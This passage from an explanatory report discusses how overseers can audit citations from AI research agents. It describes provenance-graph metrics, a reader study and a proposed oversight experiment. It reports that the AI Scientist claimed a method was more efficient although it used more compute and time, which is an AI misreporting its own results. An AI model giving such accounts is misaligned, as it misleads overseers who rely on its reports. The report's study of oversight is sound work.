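A developer can also make the citations easier to audit. In a position paper from February, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that research agents record how each claim follows from its sources. The record is a graph with three kinds of nodes (sources, reasoning steps and claims), and its links state whether one item supports or contradicts another. They suggest four measures, which the table applies to the invented jet engine verdict:

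| Measure | Definition | Jet engine verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete recorded path back to their sources | 3 of 3, if the predictor records a path for each |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations whose source supports the claim | 2 of 3 |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between the retrieved sources that the agent reports | 0 of 1 |
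| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim | Unknown |

Contradiction transparency is the most useful addition to an ordinary citation check, because it covers everything the agent retrieved, including pages it did not cite. The roll call was in the predictor's packet and conflicts with the editorial's account of the opposition, so leaving it out lowers the score. However, the measure does not account for conflicting evidence outside the packet.

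None of the measures tests evidence dependence, so a model that already knew Gates's opinion could still record a neat path from the transcript to its statement. Rasheed and colleagues want reviewers to be able to test what would happen if the evidence changed, but propose no score for this. They also leave out match, because they study scientific reports, not forecasts of what someone will conclude.

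They define a research agent as auditable if verifying its claims takes far less effort than generating them. Their main example suggests that they mean the effort of doing the research by hand, which is also what matters to an overseer, rather than the minutes a system takes to write a report. In that example, The AI Scientist, an automated research system from Sakana, was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. Its new method used 23% more computing operations and took 18% longer, but the system claimed in its paper that the method was more efficient, on the grounds that accuracy had improved. Independent evaluators needed hours to work out what had happened, about as long as original research would have taken.

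The results in that case were real, but they were evidence about a different question. A predictor could make the same mistake by collecting good evidence on whether Zaccaria's statement was true when its task was to forecast the voter's opinion. A graph that linked the task to the evidence might make the mistake easier to notice. But Rasheed and colleagues report no experiment with people using such graphs, so nobody knows whether the graphs would make audits faster. Their suggestion of estimating audit effort by counting the steps and sources behind a claim is also untested, and one long legal opinion may take longer to check than five short news reports.

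### The missing experiment

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, argues that human oversight is itself a stage of verification whose reliability researchers have to establish. A limited literature search in October 2026 found no experiment that establishes how reliably people can audit predicted slow judgments by checking the attached citations.

The closest evidence comes from the second part of the study by Jain and colleagues, in which people rated the sentences the AI system was less sure about. Some worked without help, while others saw different parts of the system's output. People who saw only its search results and exact quotations did better than those without help when the system's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and about as well when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw the system's reasoning and verdicts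 did worse than those without help on the sentences the system got wrong.

After the raters had more practice, quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy. Like the other experiments with readers, the study tested judgments of factual accuracy, not judgments of what a particular person would conclude.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) offers a useful model for a direct test, although it was written for AI judgment in science. Its procedure is to establish the answer independently, keep a verified reference copy and introduce one known error. For predicted slow judgments, an experiment could go like this:

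1. A first group of people research questions that no fact-checker has covered, for up to five hours each. They never see a prediction, and software records which pages they open.
2. A predictor that has seen some of each person's earlier judgments forecasts the new ones, with citations.
3. The researchers prepare altered copies of some reports without changing the verdict. One copy contains a wrong figure, and another omits the main opposing page. In a third, the model gives its verdict without any documents and adds citations afterwards, and the researchers use only cases where the verdict stays the same.
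4. A second group of people act as overseers. Some see only the verdict, some see the verdict with its citations, and some read the evidence before they see the verdict. They decide whether to accept each prediction, and the researchers record how long they take.
5. The researchers compare how many wrong predictions each group rejects and how many correct ones it accepts.

The altered copies would show which problems overseers notice and how often a bad citation makes them reject a correct prediction. Some of the correct predictions should be about people who reached a mistaken conclusion, because an evidence check is most likely to reject those predictions.

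Suppose overseers reject half of the wrong predictions when they see only the verdict, and researchers want to detect a rise to 70% when overseers also see citations. The researchers would need about 93 independent decisions about wrong predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the predictor is wrong 20% of the time, 100 slow judgments would supply about 20 wrong predictions, and five overseers per group could judge each of them. Decisions about the same prediction are not fully independent, so the researchers would need somewhat more data than this. The slow judgments alone would take at least 500 hours if each lasted the full five hours.
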